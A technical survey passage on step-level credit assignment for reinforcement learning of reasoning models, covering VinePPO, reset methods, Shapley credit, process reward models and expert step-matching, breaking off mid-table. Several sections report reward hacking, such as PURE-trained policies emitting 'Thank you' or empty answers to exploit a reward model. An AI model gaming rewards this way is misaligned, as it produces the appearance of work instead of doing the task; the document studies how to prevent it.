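*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) keeps PPO's way of updating the model but replaces its value network with sampling. It divides each solution into steps and has the model write K continuations from every step boundary, including the start, where it has only the problem. It then compares the average rewards before and after each step and uses the result for training. Later, He and Li made the same comparison to measure steps rather than to train a model.

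The default is K = 9. The continuations only supply the values, and the update applies to the original solution.

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the predictions of PPO's value network against averages over 256 continuations, which are close to the true values. The predictions were often poor, and the network did barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps.

They also found that most steps barely change the chance of success. GRPO gives every step in an answer the same credit, so it rewards or penalises many steps that deserve almost none. Small effects are also the hardest to measure, so sampling is least reliable for the steps where this uniform credit is most wrong.

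On the MATH and GSM8K benchmarks, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and the other methods tested. It overtook PPO in as little as a third of the training time, even though the extra sampling made each update slower. Accuracy improved with larger values of K, the number of continuations sampled from each step. VinePPO and PPO both trained on ordinary chain-of-thought, so the gains are evidence for better credit assignment rather than for a stepwise format.

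### What can nine continuations show?

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so an estimate of a value v from K continuations has a variance of v(1 − v) ÷ K. A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates. Its standard error is:

√[(v₀(1 − v₀) + v₁(1 − v₁)) ÷ K]

Here v₀ is the chance of success before the step, and v₁ is the chance after it. In the failed pens rollout, the chance goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.1, then to 0. With K = 9, the standard error for the wrong subtraction is √[(0.24 + 0.09) ÷ 9], or about 0.19. For the multiplication, it is √[(0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 9], or about 0.23. The last step has less noise because the program already has the final reward.

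| Step | True advantage | GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation | VinePPO, with one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 ± 0.23 |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.19 |
| 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 ± 0.10 |

The wrong subtraction can usually be detected, since its estimate is negative about 99% of the time. The multiplication's effect is harder to detect because its estimate is negative about a quarter of the time and exactly zero about one time in six. Reducing that estimate's standard error to 0.05, half the size of the effect, would require 196 continuations from each boundary.

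Noisy credit can still be better than uniform credit. GRPO's credit for the multiplication is off by 0.6 every time this rollout occurs. VinePPO's typical error is 0.23, and its errors average out to zero if the model writes the same rollout many times. GRPO's errors average out only across different rollouts.

Many real steps have smaller effects than the multiplication. In He and Li's measurements, the student's steps changed the chance of success by 0.02 to 0.03 on average. Estimating a step's effect with a standard error of 0.03 can take more than 500 continuations per boundary.

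Neighbouring steps also share an estimate. If the nine continuations after 96 do well by chance, the multiplication looks better than it is and the subtraction looks worse by the same amount.

### The cost of sampling

For a solution with ten steps of equal length, generating nine continuations from each prefix produces about 50 times as much text as the solution itself. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) measured the GPU time needed to do this for one solution to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. A 4-billion-parameter model took about 80 GPU-hours in total to generate 20 continuations from each of up to 40 boundaries per solution.

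Ielanskyi and colleagues' estimates of a prefix's chance of success had a standard deviation below 0.1 after only about five continuations. A prefix with an even chance of success would need 25, so most of these prefixes probably led almost always to success or almost always to failure. The researchers also tried cutting the continuations short, but this biased the estimates because many of the lost continuations would have reached the right answer.

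Restarting from text can add its own noise. Zhang points out that feeding a prefix back into a model does not restore the exact internal state the model had while writing it, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ.

Another way to reduce computation is to reuse evidence from other attempts. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes a value model that takes other rollouts as input for its predictions. Its credit estimates become more accurate with more rollouts, though each additional rollout helps less.

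### Restarting from a single step

Shared-prefix resampling can also concentrate on one boundary and train on the continuations themselves. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (May 2026) introduces two methods of this kind, Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) and Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO). Both have the model write one thought at a time, as in the Thought MDP. For each problem, training proceeds as follows:

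1. The model solves the problem repeatedly until an attempt fails. The program sets the failed attempt aside and puts the earlier, successful ones in a base group.
2. The model writes more solutions until the base group has four.
3. The program picks a step in the failed attempt. RRPO picks one at random. SRPO shows the model its own numbered steps and uses the one it names as the first mistake.
4. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model writes four continuations from what remains.
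5. The program calculates advantages within each group of four, using GRPO's formula.
6. The update uses both groups but masks the shared prefix, which means that it leaves those tokens out.

If every attempt succeeds, the program falls back on ordinary GRPO.

Masking the shared prefix removes gradient updates that would mostly cancel anyway, because advantages within a group add up to zero. They would cancel exactly if every continuation had equal weight, but GRPO averages over the length of each rollout. With the mask, this average covers only the new text, so each token in a short continuation gets more weight.

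In the pens rollout, the step the program picks determines how often the four continuations differ in outcome. If they all succeed or all fail, the group provides no signal.

| Restart at | Remaining text | Chance of success | Chance that the four results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Problem only | 0.5 | 88% |
| Subtraction | Problem and 96 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Division | Problem, 96 and 71 | 0.1 | 34% |

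Restarting at the multiplication is the same as running GRPO again, while restarting at the division usually produces four failures. SRPO tries to restart at the subtraction, where the results are likely to differ and the update excludes the correct multiplication. Every token within a continuation still gets the same advantage, though.

MetaAct-RL restarts just after a mistake so that the model learns to repair it, while SRPO aims to restart just before one so that the model can avoid it.

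The Meta researchers leave out the first failed attempt so that the remaining rollouts are independent samples, but this biases the base group slightly towards success. If the model solves a problem half the time, the base group will average about 62% correct. As a result, both successes and failures look slightly worse than they should.

### Why the restart point should matter

The theory behind RRPO and SRPO builds on Conservative Policy Iteration, a 2002 method for improving a policy in small, safe updates. The method visits random states, tries random actions there and estimates how good those actions are. It then moves the policy part of the way towards the best actions it found.

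Call a state improvable if at least one available action has an advantage of τ or more, and let p be the share of visited states that are improvable. A credit-assignment oracle is a test that recognises these states. The theorem compares random restarts with restarts that the oracle restricts to improvable states:

| Restarts | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement from one update |
|---|---|---|
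| Random | N₀ ÷ (τ²p²) | τ²p² ÷ (8HR) |
| Improvable states only | N₀ ÷ τ² | τ²p ÷ (16HR) |

H is the number of steps, R is the maximum reward, and N₀ is the same in both rows.

Suppose p = 0.1, so that only one state in ten offers an improvement. The oracle then reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1 ÷ p², or 100, because without it the average advantage is a tenth as large and takes 100 times as many samples to detect. Small steps are hard to measure for the same reason. The oracle also raises the guaranteed improvement by a factor of 1 ÷ (2p), or 5. This factor would be 10 if the constants in the two guarantees were equal, but they are 8 and 16.

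The program also has to find the improvable states, which takes about ten oracle queries for every state it keeps when p = 0.1, though the theory assumes that queries take little compute compared with sampling. If more than half of all states are improvable, the oracle's guarantee is the lower of the two.

The factor of 100 doesn't transfer directly to SRPO and RRPO. Both restart only within failed solutions, where improvable states should be more common. N₀ also grows with the number of possible actions, which is extremely large when an action is a whole thought. SRPO's oracle is only the model's own prediction of where its solution went wrong.

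### What restarts changed in practice

The Meta researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, with a budget of about eight rollouts per problem for every method. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table gives a selection, with the mean and standard deviation over three training runs:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
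|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | | |
| Olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 6.7 | 5.6 ± 1.6 | 7.8 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 2.7 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
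| **OLMo-3-7B** | | | | |
| StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 ± 4.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 66.6 ± 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
| Materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 ± 2.6 | 37.9 ± 18.9 | 55.9 ± 0.6 |
| Physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

With Qwen, no method beat the original model on olympiad problems, the type used for training. The large gains were on science and commonsense questions. SRPO may have taught a general skill that was more useful on those questions, but it may also have made the model's answers more complete or easier to extract. GRPO's spread of 16.7 points on CommonsenseQA suggests that something other than reasoning ability varied between runs.

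The choice of step also mattered more with OLMo than with Qwen. With Qwen, random restarts accounted for most of SRPO's lead over GRPO on CommonsenseQA, materials science and physics. With OLMo, they scored well below GRPO on the same three benchmarks and varied widely between runs, while SRPO was ahead and more stable.

The methods differed more clearly in the coding experiment. OLMo trained on 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, and its reward was the fraction of tests its program passed. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than GRPO and RRPO, and it matched their pass rates two to three times faster. RRPO performed much like GRPO, so restarting helped here only when the model chose the step. The evaluation used the same problems with different tests, so it measured how fast the model learned those problems, not how well it would do on new ones.

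To check the model's choices, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 identify the first mistake in the failed coding solutions, which averaged about 17 thoughts. About half of SRPO's restarts began before the mistake. At least one of the four continuations was correct for 28.7% of these restarts, compared with 16.3% of restarts that kept the mistake.

Better localisation would therefore probably help, but the comparison does not show how much, because a very early restart also counts as clean and the two sets of prefixes may differ in problem difficulty. Even from clean prefixes, all four continuations failed 71% of the time. A reward of only 1 or 0 would have provided no signal in those groups, but partial credit for passing some tests can still distinguish the continuations.

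### Credit when steps could come in another order

Subtracting the value before a step from the value after it makes credit depend on the order of the steps. Change the pens problem so that the model has to work out the number of faulty pens, 3 × 5 = 15, as well as the total, 12 × 8 = 96. Neither calculation depends on the other. Suppose the chances of success are:

| Calculations already written | Chance of success |
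|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Total only | 0.6 |
| Faulty pens only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the total comes first, it gets +0.1 and the faulty pens get +0.3. If the faulty pens come first, the credits swap. The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a shared payoff, averages each participant's contribution over every possible order, so each calculation gets +0.2.

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, set out the four conditions that define a Shapley value:

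- The credits add up to the total change in value.
- Two participants that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- A participant that never changes the value gets zero.
- If the payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, so are the credits.

They also prove that if the steps can come in only one order, an average over the allowed orders reduces to the value after each step minus the value before it, which is what VinePPO estimates. In the original pens problem, the subtraction uses the total and the division uses the result of the subtraction, so Shapley credit would still be +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1.

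Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SSVPO* (Sequential Shapley Value Policy Optimization), measure what each step contributes by reordering the steps and inserting them into alternative chains. This assumes that a chain still makes sense after reordering. If "96 − 15 = 81" comes before "12 × 8 = 96", the subtraction uses a number that the model has not yet derived. It also gives the result of the multiplication early, which may make the multiplication look unnecessary.

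Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating all 2^N subsets of N units, as *SCAR* (2025) notes in applying them to text. A solution with 17 steps has 131,072 subsets, so sampling nine continuations for each would require about 1.2 million continuations, compared with 153 for VinePPO. SCAR, a method for training on human preferences, reduces the computation by grouping the units and calculating an approximation called the Owen value.

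SSVPO shortens solutions by finding steps with zero credit. Across seven benchmarks, Li and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 11.6%, 18.1% fewer tokens and 1.6 times the reasoning efficiency of ordinary methods. SSVPO also outperformed VinePPO and Guo and colleagues' Segment Policy Optimization. The maximum gain of 11.6% does not measure how much reordering alone adds to VinePPO's before-and-after comparison.

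Bao and colleagues train a small network to predict success from numerical representations of all the steps, without any reordering or new continuations. They then change the network's input gradually from a blank to the actual solution and add up each step's influence on the prediction. The intermediate inputs do not correspond to any readable solution, so this method measures what the network responds to, not what would happen if the language model wrote something else.

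### Redistributing the reward without new continuations

RREDCoT, a method by Ielanskyi and colleagues, also avoids sampling. It adapts RUDDER, a 2019 method that moves a delayed reward to the points where the expected reward changes. The total reward must stay the same, so the steps' shares must add up to 1.

In the failed pens rollout, the true values change by +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1 over the three steps, which totals −0.5. Dividing each change by the total gives shares of −0.2, 1 and 0.2. Multiplying these shares by GRPO's advantage of −1 gives the steps credits of +0.2, −1 and −0.2. Training then makes the multiplication slightly more likely, and most of the penalty falls on the wrong subtraction.

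RREDCoT has to estimate those changes. After each segment, it calculates two probabilities from the model:

- the probability of the correct answer if the model answered immediately
- the probability of a known reference solution.

RREDCoT assigns each segment a share of the credit based on how much it changes the sum of two probabilities, that of an immediate correct answer and that of a reference solution. He and Li's training method uses only the first, which correlated weakly with a step's measured advantage. The reference solution is meant to capture progress made before the model can answer correctly. Calculating these probabilities takes little compute because the model only scores existing text. Sampling the MATH-500 solutions took about 80 GPU-hours, while running RREDCoT on them took about 0.3 GPU-hours.

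RREDCoT depends mainly on the reference solution, so it needs more information than a final answer and underestimates the value of any route the reference does not follow. For example, a model could count the good pens box by box and be close to the right answer while making the reference solution less likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics.

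In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with responses of up to 25,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Average, including Minerva and MATH-500 | 61.5 | 72.2 | 74.5 |

Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as without redistribution. RREDCoT's average lead over GRPO is 2.3 points, and its 5.8-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than two of the exam's 30 questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the division of credit, because the two runs used different learning rates, and RREDCoT appears to have used the probability of the reference answer as its reward, while GRPO used an ordinary correctness check.

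A smaller experiment replaced the reference with the model's own answer. The program made every share positive, so a step's share could change the strength of its reward or penalty but not turn one into the other. RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO-trained models on three of five benchmarks and lower on the other two.

### Making the model unlearn a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model instead of the text. They argue that if a program deletes or alters a step, the model may compensate by working out the same thing later. Their measure, interventional step credit (ISC), works as follows:

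1. The model reads the solution up to the step and answers immediately.
2. A short round of training makes a copy of the model less likely to write the step, while a penalty keeps its other behaviour close to the original.
3. The program compares how confident the original and the copy are in the original's answer.

ISC is the size of the change, in either direction, in the answer's average log-probability. The answer does not have to be correct. A high score for "96 − 15 = 71" would therefore mean that the calculation behind it affects the model's answer, but not that it helps. This differs from the advantages that VinePPO estimates, which measure changes in expected reward.

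The method assumes that making a sentence less likely also suppresses the calculation behind it and damages little else. Li and colleagues found that unlearning high-scoring steps changed the model's answers far more than unlearning low-scoring ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions was similar in both cases, so general damage does not seem to explain the difference.

Calculating ISC for a step takes its own copy of the model and five training updates, so a solution with 100 steps would take 500 updates, too many to run during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues therefore calculated ISC in advance for 1,000 correct solutions per model, labelled the top 40% of steps as important, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels.

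Their training method, IGPO, uses these predictions to shorten reasoning. A correct answer earns a reward of up to 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.15 that grows with its length. This penalty can give a long but correct solution a negative advantage, which IGPO cancels for important steps. When a correct solution has a positive advantage, IGPO reduces the reward for unimportant steps to 70% or 50%, depending on the model. Every step in a wrong solution gets the same credit, so the method cannot locate the mistake in the failed pens rollout.

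The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. TLMRE uses the same type of length penalty without step credit, and AttnPO measures a step's importance by how much attention the model gives it.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5 | 7,754 | 69.4 | 6,557 |
| TLMRE | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
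| AttnPO | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |
| IGPO | 62.9 | 3,319 | 73.9 | 2,491 |

IGPO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 62%. It used 18% fewer tokens than TLMRE on the small model and 41% fewer on the larger one, but was only 0.7 and 0.2 points more accurate. Its step credit therefore mainly helps the model skip unnecessary work. When Li and colleagues instead labelled the steps with a simpler test that altered the text, accuracy was similar and responses were somewhat longer, so part of that benefit does not depend on unlearning.

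## How can each step be scored directly?

A process reward model scores each step from the text already written, without the many full continuations that sampling from step boundaries requires. It is usually a language model with a small scoring layer, and it reads the problem and the steps so far, then outputs a score for the latest step. The scores have to stay accurate while the policy learns to raise them.

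### From human labels to automatic ones

Researchers at OpenAI built the first large set of step labels, PRM800K, from human annotators' ratings in 2023. Another team soon replaced the annotators with sampling to build Math-Shepherd, a dataset in which a step's label depends on whether continuations from that step reach the right answer. VinePPO later used similar sampling during training, but a process reward model needs sampling only once, to produce the labels it learns from, and can then score new steps with little compute.

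Researchers first used these models to choose between finished solutions (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Summation*). The usual method scores each solution by its worst step and picks the solution with the highest score. When Cheng and colleagues used their process reward model to choose from 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, 62.6% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single attempt.

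Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that labels based on sampling do not measure correctness. Suppose a program accepts a step if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. After the wrong subtraction in the pens problem, each continuation has a 10% chance of succeeding, so the program would accept the wrong step 57% of the time.

Jia and colleagues train a process reward model from final answers alone, using the rule that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step. The model estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error. It is trained so that a weighted average of these estimates, with more weight on the higher ones, predicts whether the final answer is wrong. Using only the highest estimate didn't work because the last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model learned to predict errors from that prefix and gave uninformative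 scores to the rest.

The method beat other process reward models trained on final answers, both at finding errors in mathematical solutions and at choosing between solutions. These tests did not involve training a policy. The rule also misses mistakes that don't change the final answer. For example, the rollout that got 98 pens and still filled 9 bags would count as free of errors.

### Why DeepSeek did without process rewards

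DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the process.

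DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It added that its failure did not prove the approach can't work. Reward hacking was also a concern with models that judge whole responses. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a learned model of human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to hacking.

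Later researchers have mostly worked around the problem of defining a step. Jia and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, and methods for agents usually treat each turn as a step. Researchers have made more progress on judging correctness, for example by having a prover check formal claims, as PRoSFI does, or by comparing the model's work with a reference solution. They have found reward hacking harder to eliminate.

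### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the hacking on how training combines the scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the sum of the rewards that follow it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 1.9. Adding a harmless filler step that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 2.8, although the solution is no better.

Their method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), uses the minimum instead. The minimum is 0.2 with or without the filler. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero:

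| Step | Score | Return with summed rewards | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Training then subtracts a baseline calculated from other responses to the same problem. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores. With Cheng and colleagues' setting, the three scores become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. The rest of the training program can add up these rewards as usual.

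They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed rewards, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. It had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, without going on to solve it. Training with the minimum reward instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Both versions used the same process reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of how scores are converted into credit.

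The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The last column combines step scores with answer checks on only a tenth of the problems:

| Model | Before training | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores alone did about as well as training with answer checks, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 with about 30% as many updates. Combining the two did better on all three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the combination's 5-point lead over answer checks came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60.0% for answer checks. The average lead on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. The gains on Qwen2.5-7B were more even, at 4 to 5 points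 on four of the five benchmarks.

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With step scores alone, the policy began to exploit the reward model around update 270, and similar hacking occurred in every such run. Some responses were just "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", and others were empty. Using the minimum step score removes the incentive to add steps, but leaving steps out can never lower that minimum. Answer checks on a tenth of the problems were enough to stop the hacking.

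They did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, training collapsed at update 365. The model had started to produce long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. The process reward model did not penalise the repetition, which was absent from its training data.

### Making extra steps costly

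*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), in which a reward model estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to take the solution off course, given that all earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is log(1 − h).

This reward is never positive, and the rewards for a whole solution add up to the logarithm of its estimated chance of being correct. If three steps have chances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 of staying on course, the product is 0.144 and the total reward is its logarithm, −1.94. Adding a filler step with a 0.9 chance of staying on course lowers the total to −2.04, so the reward now slightly penalizes padding.

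Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Averaged over the six mathematics benchmarks they report, the results were:

| Reward | Step scores only | Step scores and answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9 | |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

Training with answer checks alone averaged 43.7, so CRM did better without checking any answers during training. However, nearly half its lead came from four questions on the 30-question AIME 2024. With the ordinary process reward model, scores rose quickly while the policy's responses grew long and repetitive and its accuracy fell, a decline that CRM's policy did not show.

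CRM still depends on step labels. Its reward model was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, including the position of the first error in each wrong solution. When Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model without those positions and used it to choose from 128 solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. When they kept the positions for a tenth of the wrong solutions, accuracy was 47.6%.

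### Asking a general model whether a step helped

A capable enough model may be able to score steps without training on step labels. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that complete household tasks in a text-based game (ALFWorld) or buy products from a simulated shop (WebShop). Each turn counts as a step.

After each rollout, their method, DM-PRM, gives a general-purpose model a log of the agent's actions. For every step, the model estimates the probability that the step made progress. The program compares each probability with the average for the task and adds the result to GRPO's advantage:

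step credit = (probability − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation has a minimum of 0.1, which keeps tiny differences from producing large credits. Unlike GRPO's advantage, this credit can distinguish useful steps from useless ones when every rollout fails. Such failures were common early in training, when all eight rollouts failed on 9 of the first 16 household tasks and 14 of the first 16 shopping tasks.

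Fan and colleagues found that a fair comparison between steps depends on the type of action. In WebShop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low on average and searches scored high. Comparing all steps together would have trained the agent to browse and avoid buying, much as summed rewards led PURE's policy to discuss problems without solving them. They therefore compared WebShop purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches.

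With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent, adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on household tasks in familiar rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% in the shop. The agents wrote in the same format with both methods, so these gains come from the additional feedback. Other step-level methods, which compare rollouts that pass through the same situation, already reached 86% to 93% on the household tasks. Adding DM-PRM to one of them, GraphGPO, raised its success rate from 88.6% to 94.0%.

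The scoring model also receives the rollout's outcome, so DM-PRM distributes a known result among the steps instead of judging them independently. These experiments do not show whether a general model could score steps in a long mathematical argument, where recognising progress may be as hard as solving the problem.

### Matching an expert one step at a time

If an expert solution is available, a program can compare the model's steps with the expert's. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, do this in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SRL, is intended for problems that the model almost never solves, on which outcome rewards provide no signal. It works as follows:

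1. A stronger model writes a correct solution with N steps.
2. A program turns the solution into N − 1 training prompts. Each contains the problem and all the expert's steps before a certain point.
3. The model thinks privately inside tags and then commits to an action, which is its version of the next step.
4. The program compares the action with the expert's step and ignores the private thinking.
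5. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same step.

The three-step pens solution gives two prompts:

| Prompt | Step to match |
|---|---|
| The problem | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| The problem and 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 |

The last step is never a target. The model receives a reward right after each action, so it does not have to finish the solution, and a mistake in one step cannot reduce the reward for another. The reward depends only on the action, but GRPO's update also covers the private thinking that led to it, so the model can develop its own way of reasoning towards the expert's steps.

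The reward is the similarity of the two pieces of text:

R = 2M ÷ T

T is the combined length of the two texts, and M is the length of the text that matches. To calculate M, the program finds the longest continuous stretch that appears in both texts, then looks for further matches to the left and right of it. Identical steps score 1, and an action in the wrong format scores −1.

This measures similar wording, which is not the same as correct reasoning. If the expert's step is "x=5" and the program compares the text character by character, the rewards are:

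| Model's step | Correct? | M | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x=5 | Yes | 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
| x=6 | No | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 5=x | Yes | 1 | 6 | 0.33 |

Longer steps have the same problem. When each is compared with "96 - 15 = 81", the wrong step "96 - 15 = 71" scores 0.92, while the correct step "81 = 96 - 15" scores 0.58. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give the wrong one an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1.

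Deng and colleagues leave a comparison of similarity measures to future work. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes the same flaw in training web agents, where "100" and "1000" look similar but may have very different consequences. It first checks that two actions are of the same type, then compares the details that matter, such as which button the agent clicks. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model to compare the meaning of steps. It gives credit for each point in the reference solution only once, so an agent cannot earn more by repeating itself.

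### How much did step-by-step matching help?

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek R1, which had already divided its solutions into numbered steps. The first three columns of results average 32 attempts per problem. The last column averages seven scores, made up of the four shown and the results of a single, most-likely attempt on AMC23 and each AIME:

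| Training | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's full reasoning | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's final solutions | 36.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| SRL | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 36.4 | 26.9 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 36.4 | 28.3 |

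The published average for SRL is 27.6, but its seven scores average 26.9.

Training the model to imitate the solutions token by token made it much worse, while training it on the same solutions with SRL made it slightly better. SRL scored 2.4 points higher than outcome-reward training. Adding outcome-reward training after SRL gained another 1.4 points, plausibly because checking the final answer can correct some of the errors that the text-similarity reward reinforces.

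To see how much of the gain came from dividing the solution, Deng and colleagues also rewarded the model for matching the expert's whole solution at once. This version averaged 25.9, so the similarity reward accounted for 1.4 points of SRL's lead and working step by step for another 1.0. Part of that 1.0 may come from something other than better credit assignment, because SRL also lets the model practise from the expert's partial solutions.

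Results from another method, R³, suggest that those partial solutions matter. R³ starts the model near the end of an expert solution, gradually moves the starting point back towards the beginning, and rewards only the final answer. It averaged 26.6, almost the same as SRL.

SRL's results also depended on discarding prompts for which every attempt earned nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, about the same as for the untrained model.

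For software tasks, the action is the command that the agent runs. Deng and colleagues divided 5,000 successful agent runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 training examples. They tested the resulting model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues:

| Model | Given the files to edit | Has to find the files |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B, fine-tuned on expert runs | 8.4% | 4.2% |
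| SRL | 14.8% | 8.6% |

SRL resolved nearly twice as many issues as SWE-Gym-7B, and slightly more than twice as many when the model had to find the files itself. The two models started from the same base but learned from different expert runs, so some of the difference may come from the data. SRL was not compared with outcome-reward training on these tasks.

### Replacing the first wrong step

SRL trains the model to continue from an expert's work. Intervention Training, or InT, which Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce in *InT*, keeps the model's own work up to its first mistake. The procedure is:

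1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement.
3. The program discards replacements that give away the final answer. It then samples 32 continuations from each of the others and keeps those that lead to at least one correct answer.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the original steps before the mistake, followed by the replacement.
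5. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward follows.

In the failed pens rollout, the model would learn to write "12 × 8 = 96" followed by "96 − 15 = 81". This reinforces the correct multiplication even though the original attempt failed. The wrong subtraction isn't explicitly penalized, but it becomes less likely because the replacement becomes more likely.

InT relies on the idea that comparing an attempt with a known solution is easier than solving the problem. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each:

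| Continue from | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
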